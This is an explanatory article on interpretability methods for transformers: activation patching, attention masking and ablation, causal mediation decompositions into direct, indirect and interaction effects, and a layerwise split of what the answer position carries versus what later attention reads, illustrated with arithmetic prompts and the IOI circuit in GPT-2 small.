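# When a transformer's layers hand off a computation: measuring cumulative mediation across depth

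## How information moves through a transformer and how researchers intervene on it

Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, neural networks that take a text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers, punctuation marks) and predict the next one. A good prediction often depends on information from several places in the text. After "Calculate: 120+303 =", the right next token depends on both numbers and the plus sign, but the network computes its prediction from a single vector, the one at the last token. Information about the numbers therefore has to reach that vector by some layer, and after that layer the computation at the last token may not require anything more from the earlier tokens.

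Mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute their outputs, has several ways of finding that depth. Most of them change something at one layer, let the rest of the network run, measure how much the answer changes, and repeat this at every layer. "Cumulative mediation" is a convenient but nonstandard label for what these experiments measure. In statistics, mediation means an effect that passes through something in between. Papers use the terms cumulative ablation, suffix knockout, layer sweeps and patching profiles.

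### The grid of positions and layers

The computation forms a grid, with token positions along one side and layers along the other. Each position keeps one vector, the residual stream, which starts out as an embedding, a learned vector that stands for the token. Every layer then adds two things to it. In a simplified form of the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the state of position i after layer l is

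h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the output of the layer's attention sublayer and m the output of its MLP, a small feed-forward network. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. After layer l the state is the embedding plus a running sum of 2l additions.

The MLP at a position works only on that position's own vector, while attention connects positions. In each attention head, a position computes a query from its own vector and compares it with a key from every position to produce scores. A mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, so information flows only from left to right. A softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, which are also computed from each position. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) bases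 its method on the fact that any critical information from an earlier token must pass through attention, the only route between positions. An earlier token's key affects how much weight it receives, and its value affects what the head adds.

*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) uses the running example's prompt template on Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. The template ends in a space, so the last token, or answer position, is that space. Llama-3's tokenizer treats each three-digit number as one token, so the model predicts the whole sum, 423, as a single next token. It gets about 99% of such sums right. Before layer 1, the answer position holds a vector for a space, which is the same for every sum. The position of "120" can't hold information about the 303, which comes after it. The position of "303" can read from "120", so the addition could happen there, with a later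 layer carrying the finished 423 to the final space. Alternatively, the final space could collect the two operands separately, and the MLPs at that position could add them. The model's inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish these schedules.

At what depth does the answer position hold enough information for the remaining layers to produce 423 without attending to earlier positions? The vector at that depth might already encode 423, or it might hold 120 and 303, which the remaining layers would still have to add.

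Researchers intervene on the network because inspecting it without changing it cannot show whether the model uses a piece of information. A head may put heavy weight on "303" and add something that later layers ignore. Probes, small classifiers trained to read a variable from hidden states, have a related weakness. As Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) stress in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a representation may contain information that the model never uses.

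### Matched prompts and patching

Activation patching, as described in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), starts from two prompts that differ in one respect and have different answers. For example, the base run could use "Calculate: 120+303 =", whose answer is 423, and the source run "Calculate: 120+514 =", whose answer is 634. The two prompts have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up. The experimenter saves the internal states of the source run, then reruns the base prompt, replacing chosen states with the saved ones and letting all later computation proceed. If the output moves from 423 towards 634, the copied states carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. (Papers also call base and source recipient and donor, or corrupted and clean.) Yan keeps only pairs on which the unmodified model answers both prompts correctly,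 so that an arithmetic error is not mistaken for a failed transfer.

What the experiment can detect depends on the pair of prompts. Both prompts above are additions with numeric answers, so copying states between them doesn't show where the network represents the operation or the type of answer. If the source prompt had a minus sign instead, the same procedure would trace the operation. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence shows where it processes the language.

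Whole-state patching replaces the full residual vector at chosen positions and a chosen layer. Yan runs one version that overwrites only the answer position and another that overwrites all positions except that one. Because the residual stream is a running sum, patching the answer position at layer 20 copies everything that attention and MLPs have added there by that layer. The patch shows that the state carries the answer, or information from which later layers can compute it, but not which sublayer contributed the decisive part.

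Patching a sublayer's output replaces only one term of the sum, so the vector changes by a(source) − a(base) at that layer and keeps its other contributions. Researchers also patch single heads, or several neighbouring layers together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that patching a window of MLP layers together gives a more pronounced peak than patching them one at a time and adding up the effects.

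Patching can run in either direction. Denoising puts the source run's state into the base run and tests whether that state is sufficient to produce the source answer. Noising puts the base run's state into the source run and tests whether the source answer survives without the original state. The two tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component C that is active only when both A and B are. Denoising A alone achieves nothing, since B is still wrong, but noising A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough to activate C, the pattern reverses. Addition partly resembles the first case. Suppose the source prompt changes both operands, to 240+514. Copying only the early state at "514" into the base run should then yield 120+514, or 634. This is neither prompt's answer, so a score that counts only source answers would be zero even though the state clearly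 matters.

### Masking and ablation

Patching shows where a difference between prompts is located, and masking attention shows at which layers another position needs to read it. The experimenter picks a reading position and one or more positions to hide from it, then sets the attention scores between them to minus infinity before the softmax, in every head of the chosen layers. The remaining weights increase so that they still sum to 1, which means that removing one source also amplifies the others. If a head at the answer position gives 0.5 of its weight to "303", 0.3 to the first token and 0.2 to the answer position itself, masking "303" raises the last two to 0.6 and 0.4.

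Information may have moved before the mask applies. If the equals sign has already picked up the 303 in an early layer, hiding "303" from the answer position in later layers blocks only one route. Cutting off the earlier context altogether requires masking every position that could hold a copy. Many models also put a great deal of attention on the first token, often a special marker for the beginning of the text, whatever the text says. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found that removing attention to this marker severely reduced accuracy, so the experiments never mask it. When they cut off the last token from the earlier context, it still attends to itself and to the marker.

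Ablation replaces an output with a value that carries no information about the particular prompt. The crudest choice is zero. Yan zeroes the attention sublayer's output at all positions in every layer from a chosen start layer to the last, leaving the MLPs and the residual stream in place. But a sublayer may add much the same vector on every prompt, and later layers may depend on it, so zeroing can make accuracy collapse even if the sublayer moved no information specific to the sum. Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled to replace the output with its average over a dataset, which keeps that constant part.

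Mamidanna and colleagues refine the average further. Their context-aware mean ablation replaces a token's state with the mean state at that position over many prompts that share the token but vary the other operands. For "303" in the running example, this would be an average over prompts of the form "a+303 =" with many values of a. This average still represents the number 303 in an addition problem but no longer depends on the 120. In their comparisons, simpler ways of keeping tokens from exchanging information in the early layers, such as letting each token attend only to itself, damaged the model where the context-aware mean did not.

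### Measuring the output

Researchers commonly use three measures of how far an intervention moves the answer. The first, the logit difference, is the difference between the raw scores (logits) that the network assigns to two candidate tokens, here 634 and 423, before it converts scores into probabilities. The second is the probability the network assigns to one answer. The third, exact-answer accuracy, is how often the top prediction is the right token. Yan's version for patching, strict transfer, is how often the patched run outputs the source prompt's sum.

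To compare layers or prompts, researchers usually rescale the result. Zhang and Nanda normalise the logit difference as

recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base)

so that 0 means the patch changed nothing and 1 means it had the full effect of changing the prompt. Values outside this range can occur. For noising the scale often runs the other way: in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score text by human preference, 1 means that the patch has wiped out the original preference entirely.

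A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose that all other tokens have negligible probability and that a researcher patches the answer position at two successive layers.

| Run | Logit of 634 minus logit of 423 | Recovery (logit difference) | Probability of 634 | Recovery (probability) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −6.0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 423 |
| Patched at one layer | −1.2 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 423 |
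| Patched at the next layer | +1.2 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 634 |
| Source | +6.0 | 1 | 0.998 | 1 | 634 |

Between the two patched layers, the logit difference moves by a fifth of its range, the probability by more than half, and exact-answer accuracy from 0 to 1, so the same change can look gradual or abrupt depending on the metric. Heimersheim and Nanda show this effect in a real model, GPT-2 medium, on a prompt about the location of the Eiffel Tower. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference appears as a jump in probability, while the rank of the correct answer had already jumped near layer 15. They trust the logit difference most, but it can rise because the patch lowered the base answer's logit without raising the source answer's, so the two logits are worth checking separately.

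### Origins of the methods

Causal mediation analysis came to language models from statistics. In an example of Judea Pearl's, a drug gives patients headaches, the patients take aspirin, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 as mediators, like the aspirin in Pearl's example. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that", which raised the probability of "he" relative to "she" from a ratio of about 0.14 to 13.1. They then measured how much of such a shift passes through a given component, which is called the component's indirect effect.

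Meng and colleagues used this idea to map effects across positions and layers, a method they called causal tracing. They added random noise to the embeddings of a subject such as "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle", and then restored one original state at a time. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, noise cut the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers was also effective. They considered this late effect unsurprising and focused on the earlier one, which they took as evidence that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts.

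Two results qualify that conclusion. Zhang and Nanda found that corrupting the prompt with noise produces a peak at those MLPs two to five times as high as using a matched prompt does. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the same token. The tracing procedure does not depend on the storage claim, and most later work uses it with matched prompts.

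Geva and colleagues introduced attention knockout, the masking method described above, to trace where information travels rather than where it is located. Blocking the last position from reading the subject in the middle-to-upper layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J lowered the probability of the predicted answer by up to 60%. Blocking it from reading the non-subject tokens lowered the probability by 35–45%, and the critical layers were earlier. They masked nine layers at once in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, so the results locate each transfer within a band of layers rather than at a single layer.

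*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026, *Computational Linguistics*) is the current survey of this literature. It sorts studies by the kind of component they intervene on. Most depth measurements use whole layers or sublayers as their units. Mueller and colleagues note that there are few enough of these to test them all, but judge them difficult to interpret and poorly suited to explaining a model's behaviour.

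## What it means for part of an effect to be mediated

Suppose a researcher copies one attention head's output from the source run into the base run, and the logit difference moves 60% of the way to its source value. If the effects of different routes added up, the head would carry 60% of the effect and other routes would carry the remaining 40%. In a transformer they often don't add up, and a head that scores 60% in this direction can score 20% when its base-run output is copied into the source run.

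### A mediator and the routes around it

In Judea Pearl's example of the drug that leads patients to take aspirin, the drug's total effect is the difference in outcome with and without it, when aspirin use changes as it naturally would. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2013, first presented in 2001) defines the direct and indirect effects by mixing the two situations. For the direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have without it. For the indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have with it.

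A doctor cannot observe both situations in the same patient, so Pearl spends much of the paper on the assumptions under which statisticians can estimate the mixed outcomes. With a neural network, a researcher can observe them directly by running the same model on both prompts, then running it again on one prompt with one component's state copied from the other run. The prompt corresponds to the drug, the component to the aspirin, and the output measure to the patient's recovery.

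Every component of a transformer has routes around it, which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call its bypass in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. An attention head, for example, adds one term to the residual stream. The vector from the layer below continues to the next layer whatever the head adds, and the other heads add their own terms to it. The vector and all the added terms change with the prompt. The head computes its output from the same vector that travels around it, and later layers receive only the sum. They normalise that sum and pass it through nonlinear functions, so the effect of the head's term can depend on the rest of the sum. Copying the whole residual vector at the answer position doesn't remove the bypass, because later attention can still read the other positions.

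### The four forward passes

Write Y(p, c) for the output measure when prompt p supplies everything except the component's output, which comes from run c. With one base prompt and one source prompt there are four combinations:

- Y(base, base), the untouched base run
- Y(base, source), the base run with the component's source output, which is denoising
- Y(source, base), the source run with the component's base output, which is noising
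- Y(source, source), the untouched source run

The total effect is the difference between the two untouched runs:

T = Y(source, source) − Y(base, base)

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is what changes when only the component moves to its source value, and the pure direct effect (PDE) is what changes when everything except the component does:

PIE = Y(base, source) − Y(base, base)

PDE = Y(source, base) − Y(base, base)

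If the two routes acted independently, PIE and PDE would add up to T. The interaction (INT) is the amount by which they fail to:

INT = T − PIE − PDE = Y(source, source) − Y(base, source) − Y(source, base) + Y(base, base)

Hence T = PIE + PDE + INT, which holds exactly for any network and output measure because INT is defined as the remainder.

Denoising compares Y(base, source) with the base run, so it estimates PIE. Noising compares the source run with Y(source, base). That difference, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the natural indirect effect (NIE), is

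NIE = Y(source, source) − Y(source, base) = T − PDE = PIE + INT

So noising attributes the whole interaction to the component, and denoising attributes none of it. Neither is a mistake, because the interaction appears only when the component and its bypass change together, and there is no fact about which of them it belongs to.

The decomposition comes from epidemiology. *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect* (VanderWeele, 2013) showed that what researchers often take as an indirect effect splits into a pure indirect effect and a "mediated interaction". *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes that interaction as the same contrast of four outcomes. *A unification of mediation and interaction* (VanderWeele, 2014) splits the total effect into four parts, two of which add up to what we call PDE here. The first is the effect of changing the exposure while the mediator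 stays at a fixed reference level, and the second is an interaction that depends on which level the researcher picked. For a transformer, changing the prompt while holding a head's output at zero measures the first part, with zero as the reference level. This effect can differ from PDE because the head's output may not be zero on either prompt.

The names vary from paper to paper. Pearl's "natural indirect effect" leaves the drug at its baseline, so it corresponds to PIE, not to the NIE of Vaidyanathan and colleagues. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports a "causal indirect effect" for attention heads, measured by denoising. It inserts a head's average output on prompts with intact word pairs ("Hot → Cold, Big → Small") into prompts with scrambled pairs ("House → Cold, Eagle → Small"). Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses "indirect effect" for the change caused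 by noising, which puts the counterfactual prompt's activation into the original run. Readers comparing indirect effects from different papers therefore have to check which run received the patch.

### Redundant and joint causes

This example has two attention heads, H and K. We measure H, so K belongs to H's bypass. The hypothetical outputs below are logit differences, shifted to be 0 in the base run and 10 in the source run.

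| How the heads combine | Base run | H denoised | H noised | Source run | PIE | PDE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Partly redundant | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 | −4 | 2 |
| Redundant (H or K) | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Joint (H and K) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

In the redundant case, either head can produce the source answer on its own. Denoising H yields the full effect of 10. Noising H changes nothing, because K is still in its source state and produces the answer. PIE and PDE therefore sum to 20, twice the total effect, and an interaction term of −10 corrects for the double counting.

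The joint case resembles a drug that activates proteins in the body and then needs them to attack the disease, an example that *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* takes from Pearl and Mackenzie. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the drug works. For the heads, denoising H gives 0 because K is still in its base state, while noising H removes the whole effect.

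In a denoising study, the additive and partly redundant heads would both appear to mediate 60% of the effect. Noising gives 60% for the additive head and 20% for the partly redundant one. The percentages also don't have to sum to 100% across components. In the redundant case, denoising gives 100% for both H and K, and noising gives 0% for both. In the joint case, denoising gives 0% for both and noising gives 100%. "This component mediates 60% of the answer" is therefore incomplete without the direction of patching. It also needs the counterfactual prompt, since the base prompt determines both the component's starting state and the state of everything around it.

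### Interaction as curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive where the interaction comes from. Let z be the base run's residual stream at the point where the component writes, and let Ψ(z) be the output measure that the rest of the network computes from it. Moving from base to source changes the component's contribution by a vector δ_M and the bypass's by a vector δ_B. The four forward passes evaluate Ψ at z, z + δ_M, z + δ_B and z + δ_M + δ_B, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

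PIE is the change in Ψ along δ_M starting from the base corner. NIE is the change along the same vector starting from a corner that lies δ_B away. The two differ only if the slope of Ψ in the direction of δ_M changes between one edge and the other, and the rate at which a slope changes is a second derivative. Integrating along both sides of the parallelogram gives

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram. For a one-dimensional check, let Ψ(z) = z², z = 0, δ_M = 2 and δ_B = 3. The four outputs are 0, 4, 9 and 25, so PIE is 4, PDE is 9 and INT is 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12. The second derivative of z² is 2 everywhere, and 2 × 2 × 3 is also 12.

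The interaction is therefore at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature inside the parallelogram. It is zero if the prompt change leaves the component or the bypass unaffected, or if the downstream function is linear over the parallelogram. When the researchers gradually moved six heads of GPT-2 small from one prompt's value to the other's, the interaction changed roughly in proportion to the distance moved, decreasing for some heads and increasing for others.

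Because Ψ ends in the output measure, the choice of measure can create an interaction. Suppose the base run has a logit difference of −6, and the component and its bypass each add 8. The four runs then have logit differences of −6, 2, 2 and 10, and the interaction is zero. If only the two candidate answers have appreciable probability, the source answer's probabilities in the same four runs are about 0.002, 0.88, 0.88 and 1.00. The component's effect is now 88 percentage points under denoising and 12 under noising, although only the measure has changed.

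### How far the two estimates diverge in practice

To see whether this matters in real models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues computed both estimates for each attention head separately in GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They used exact patching rather than the faster gradient-based approximations. The tasks included subject–verb agreement, gender bias in pronouns, and two others that need a short description.

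In indirect object identification (IOI), the model completes a prompt such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary", the name that appears only once. In Greater-Than, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number greater than 32.

For each task, the researchers ranked the heads by mean PIE and by mean NIE and compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.989 for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether a noun is singular or plural, 0.826 for gender bias, and 0.517 for Greater-Than. For Greater-Than, then, a head's rank under denoising only roughly predicts its rank under noising.

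The choice of counterfactual prompt can greatly change the correlation, even within a single model and task. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.919 when the base prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names with none repeated, as in "Alice and Bob … Charlie".

The team found very little interaction in Tracr models, which are transformers whose weights a compiler generates from a human-written program. Researchers use compiled models as benchmarks because the correct mechanism is known. However, a method that ignores interaction could do well on them and still misrank the heads of a trained model.

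### Name movers and their backups

The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is the best place to examine individual heads because Wang and colleagues mapped it by hand in 2022 and knocked out heads both singly and in groups. Duplicate-token and induction heads help detect the repeated name, and S-inhibition heads use that information to suppress it. Name-mover heads write the correct name into the residual stream at the answer position, while negative name movers write against it. Wang and colleagues also labelled eight heads as backup name movers because their effect grew after the main name movers were knocked out.

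Vaidyanathan and colleagues report the following averages over 1,000 prompt pairs in which the base prompt has three unrelated names. Values are logit differences, and ranks run from 1 to 144. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
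| L10H10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 | −0.368 | +0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.236 | +1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | +0.000 | +0.544 | +0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 is close to the redundant case. Its source output alone moves the base run by 2.6 logits, more than any other head's, but removing that output from the source run causes a drop of only 0.3. L9H6 has the second-highest PIE, yet putting its base output into the source run improves the answer, so a researcher who used only noising would classify it as harmful. L8H6, L5H5 and L3H0 are close to the joint case. Each has almost no effect when it alone has its source output, but a substantial effect when the rest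 of the network is also in its source state.

Ranking heads by either estimate leaves out part of the circuit. Four of the eight backup heads behave like name movers. Denoising (PIE) ranks them 4th, 5th, 6th and 12th, but noising (NIE) ranks them 15th, 20th, 21st and 128th because negative interaction lowers their NIE scores. If a researcher keeps the top 26 heads, the number in Wang and colleagues' circuit, noising misses one of the four, and with a cutoff of 12 it misses them all. Denoising recovers them but misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name.

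A negative interaction does not reliably identify a backup. If these four heads stand in for the name movers, each should matter more once the name movers are ablated. L10H6's effect grows by about 0.10 logits, but the other three change by less than 0.02. The largest gain in the group, about 0.60, belongs to L11H2, a head that attends to the repeated name and whose own interaction is close to zero. INT compares a head's effect in two states of the rest of the network, so it can show that something else in the network makes the head less useful, but not what. The averages also hide wide variation across prompt pairs. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE exceeds the absolute value of its mean.

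### Can a close prompt pair avoid the problem?

The curvature formula suggests using very similar prompts, since δ_M and δ_B are then short and the interaction should be small. Earlier work gives this some support. Vig and colleagues found that direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect on their gender-bias prompts, and the high correlation for subject–verb agreement fits the same pattern. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow prompt pairs for exploratory work for a related reason. Denoising tends to miss components and noising tends to flag too many, and a narrow pair moderates both tendencies. To confirm a finished hypothesis about a circuit, they instead recommend a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions.

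A narrow pair, however, tests less of the computation. When the base prompt swaps the two names in IOI, one name is still repeated, so the duplicate-token and induction heads do much the same thing in both runs. Their interaction and scores therefore become very small, and a researcher would have no reason to include them. The version with three unrelated names reveals these heads because it produces large interactions.

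Similarly worded prompts don't guarantee a small interaction either. The Greater-Than base prompt changes only the last two digits of the starting year, to 01, yet the correlation for this task was only 0.517. For the interaction to be small, the distance between the internal states, weighted by the curvature between them, has to be small, and the text of the prompts is a poor guide to that. Patching in both directions is a more direct check, which requires one additional forward pass per component and gives INT exactly.

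Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report the interaction rather than try to eliminate it by design. They follow Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), who observe in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* that statisticians often treat mediated interaction as a nuisance although it can carry clinical and biological information. In a transformer, a large INT indicates that a head's score depends on the state of the rest of the network and may change with another prompt. A negative INT with a positive PIE suggests redundancy, while a positive INT with a PIE near zero suggests that the head depends on other components. L10H7 shows a third combination, in which the head pushes towards the wrong name in both directions of patching, but less strongly when the other heads are in their source state.

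That is a reasonable case for reporting INT, but a weaker one for using it to discover what heads do, because in IOI the researchers already had Wang and colleagues' labels to compare their numbers with. The researchers concede that the circuit is unusually modular and that measuring INT doesn't remove the need to ablate heads in combination.

### Causes that are each sufficient alone

Mueller, who also co-authored *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, had argued two years earlier that the trouble lies in the counterfactual idea of a cause. David Lewis defined an event E as depending on an event C if E would occur with C and would not occur without it. Mueller uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle shatters. If only one of them had thrown, it would still have shattered, so by this test neither rock caused it. Philosophers call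 this overdetermination. In a network, two neurons might each be able to raise a third neuron's activation close to its maximum. Ablating either one alone then hardly changes the third, so a search that ablates components one at a time misses both.

Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. His example from language models is backup heads. Preempted causes are easier to find, because a researcher can ablate a component they have already found and see whether another takes over. With simultaneous causes, neither component shows up, so the researcher has no known component to ablate first.

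He considers the objection that networks are continuous, so a redundant component should have a small effect rather than none. He replies that researchers usually keep only components whose effect exceeds some threshold, which turns the graded result back into a binary one. Others might accept missing a few components, but he argues that some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, so the omissions could be systematic.

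Mueller proposes testing in both directions and keeping a component if ablating it damages the behaviour or if injecting its active value produces the behaviour. In the terms used here, a component is kept if either its NIE or its PIE is large, which handles both the redundant and the joint case. This test can still miss components. Suppose that any two of three heads are enough for the source answer. Denoising one head has no effect because a second is needed, and noising one has no effect because two remain. PIE, NIE and INT are therefore all zero for each head, and only patching the heads in pairs would reveal them. Mueller says that a search isn't guaranteed to find the whole mechanism unless it tries every combination of components, and that this is infeasible in all but very small models.

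It is uncertain how often this happens. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he thought several components with the same effect would usually each add something measurable. Later figures for L9H9 are consistent with his second point, since noising removes about nine tenths of the head's apparent contribution but leaves a tenth that can still be measured.

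## Cumulative mediation: what is already carried and what is still to be read

After layer l, the network computes its prediction only from the residual state at the answer position and from what later attention reads at other positions. Information can therefore bypass that state only through later attention, which is a simpler bypass than the one around a single attention head.

### Splitting the total effect at one layer

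Call the answer position n. In layer l+1, its query, key and value all come from h(n, l). The keys and values of the other positions come from their own states, which can't depend on position n because the mask stops earlier positions from reading later ones. The same holds in every later layer, so the output measure is a function of two inputs:

Y = F(h, K)

Here h is the residual state at the answer position after layer l, and K is the collection of keys and values that all other positions supply to the layers after l. The function F differs from layer to layer. Changing h leaves K as it was, so a researcher can take each of them from either run. Let h_b and K_b come from the base run, and h_s and K_s from the source run. With h as the mediator and K as its bypass, the mediation formula gives

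R(l) = F(h_s, K_b) − F(h_b, K_b)

A(l) = F(h_b, K_s) − F(h_b, K_b)

I(l) = T − R(l) − A(l)

The carried effect R(l) is the change in output when the answer position has its source state but later attention reads the base prompt. The read-later effect A(l) is the change when the answer position keeps its base state but later attention reads the source prompt. The interaction I(l) appears only when both change. These are the PIE, PDE and INT of the answer position's state, so T = R(l) + A(l) + I(l) holds exactly at every layer. This split has no established name or notation, but it applies the decomposition that Vaidyanathan and colleagues use for single components.

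Measuring it takes two patched runs per layer. For F(h_s, K_b), the researcher overwrites the answer position at layer l of the base run with its source state. For F(h_b, K_s), they overwrite all the other positions at layer l with their source states, which is enough because those positions' later keys and values follow from their states at that layer. These are Yan's two patches. The second run is also the noising run, because it is equivalent to the source run with the base state at the answer position. Its output falls short of the source run's by T − A(l), which equals R(l) + I(l), so noising the answer position measures R(l) + I(l), while denoising it measures R(l) alone.

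Attention itself is one source of interaction. A head's score for an earlier position is the dot product of a query q, which comes from h, and a key k, which belongs to K. If moving from base to source changes the query by δq and the key by δk, the four-run contrast for the score is

(q + δq)·(k + δk) − (q + δq)·k − q·(k + δk) + q·k = δq·δk

The state at the answer position helps determine which positions later heads attend to, and the states at the other positions determine what information those heads read. If both depend on the prompt, their combined effect may not equal the sum of their separate effects.

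The split covers a single next-token prediction. Once the model has produced a token, it predicts the next one from a new position, which can attend to the old answer position and to the whole prompt again. An answer of several tokens therefore needs a separate split for each token. This makes no difference for the sums in Llama-3, since 423 is one token.

### A worked example

Suppose that the logit difference between the source and base answers is −4 in the base run and +4 in the source run, so T = 8. A researcher measures the split at three layers and finds these invented values:

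| Layer | R | A | I | Share by denoising, R/T | Share by noising, (T − A)/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 16 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 20 | 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 87.5% | 94% |

The answer position reaches half of the effect, a value of 4, before layer 16 when measured by noising and after layer 16 when measured by denoising. If both curves are straight between the measured layers, the half-way point is at layer 13 for noising and layer 17 for denoising.

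The two patched runs at layer 16 show why. With the source state patched into the base run, the logit difference is −4 + 3 = −1. The model still prefers the base answer, so the source state isn't sufficient to produce the source answer. With the base state patched into the source run, the logit difference is −4 + 2 = −2. The model again prefers the base answer, so the source state is necessary for the source answer. Changing the direction of patching therefore moves the half-way point by four layers.

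The order of the two curves depends on the sign of I(l). In this example it is positive, so noising reaches the half-way point first. If the two routes were redundant, with later attention able to fetch an answer that the state already held, I(l) would be negative and denoising would reach that point first.

The two routes may depend on each other even when the measured interaction is zero, because a logit difference can hide an interaction. Suppose the base prompt is "Calculate: 120+303 =", the source prompt is "Calculate: 240+514 =", and at some layer the answer position has read the first operand but not the second. Copying its state from the source run into the base run gives 240+303, or 543. Copying the states of the other positions instead gives 120+514, or 634. For simplicity, assume the sum that the model computes always has a logit of 10 and every other number has a logit of 0.

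| Run | Logit of 754 | Logit of 423 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Source state at the answer position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source states at the other positions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | 10 | 0 | +10 |

Either patch alone removes the old answer, but producing the new one takes both. Measured by the logit of 754 alone, R and A are both zero and the whole effect is interaction. Measured by the logit difference, T is 20, R and A are 10 each, and I is zero, because the interactions in the two logits cancel in the subtraction. This makes it look as though the state carries half of the answer and later attention supplies the other half.

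### Prefix sweeps, suffix sweeps and windows

A sweep repeats the measurement at every layer. What R(l) and A(l) trace is easiest to see when the two prompts end in the same token, as the arithmetic prompts do. The answer position then starts with the same vector in both runs, and its state can come to differ only through what its attention reads from other positions. We can picture one switch per layer. When a layer's switch is on, attention at the answer position reads the source run's keys and values from the other positions in that layer, and when it is off, it reads the base run's. All switches are off in the base run and on in the source run. The main experimental designs differ in which ones they turn on:

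| Design | Switches on | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix sweep | Layers 1 to l | R(l) |
| Suffix sweep | Layers l+1 to the last | A(l) |
| Sliding window | A band of fixed width | The effect of that band alone |
| Single layer | One layer | The effect of that layer alone |

Patching the residual state at a single layer is already a cumulative intervention. Researchers also run these designs with masking or ablation instead of source values. Yan ran a suffix sweep by zeroing attention from a start layer to the last, and Geva and colleagues used sliding windows when they applied nine-layer masks to GPT-2.

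Moving from R(l−1) to R(l) turns on one more switch, the one for layer l. If attention in that layer reads nothing that differs between the prompts, R does not change, whatever the MLP does. The MLP could carry out the entire addition at layer l without changing R, because the earlier state already contained all the information that the later layers needed. R(l) therefore tracks the arrival of information at the answer position, but not its processing.

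Both cumulative curves divide up the total effect without remainder. R goes from 0 to T, and so does T − A, so the steps of either curve add up to T. The sizes of the steps differ, however. In the worked example they are as follows:

| Layers | Step in R | Step in T − A |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 1 | 2 |
| 11–16 | 2 | 4 |
| 17–20 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 21 to last | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

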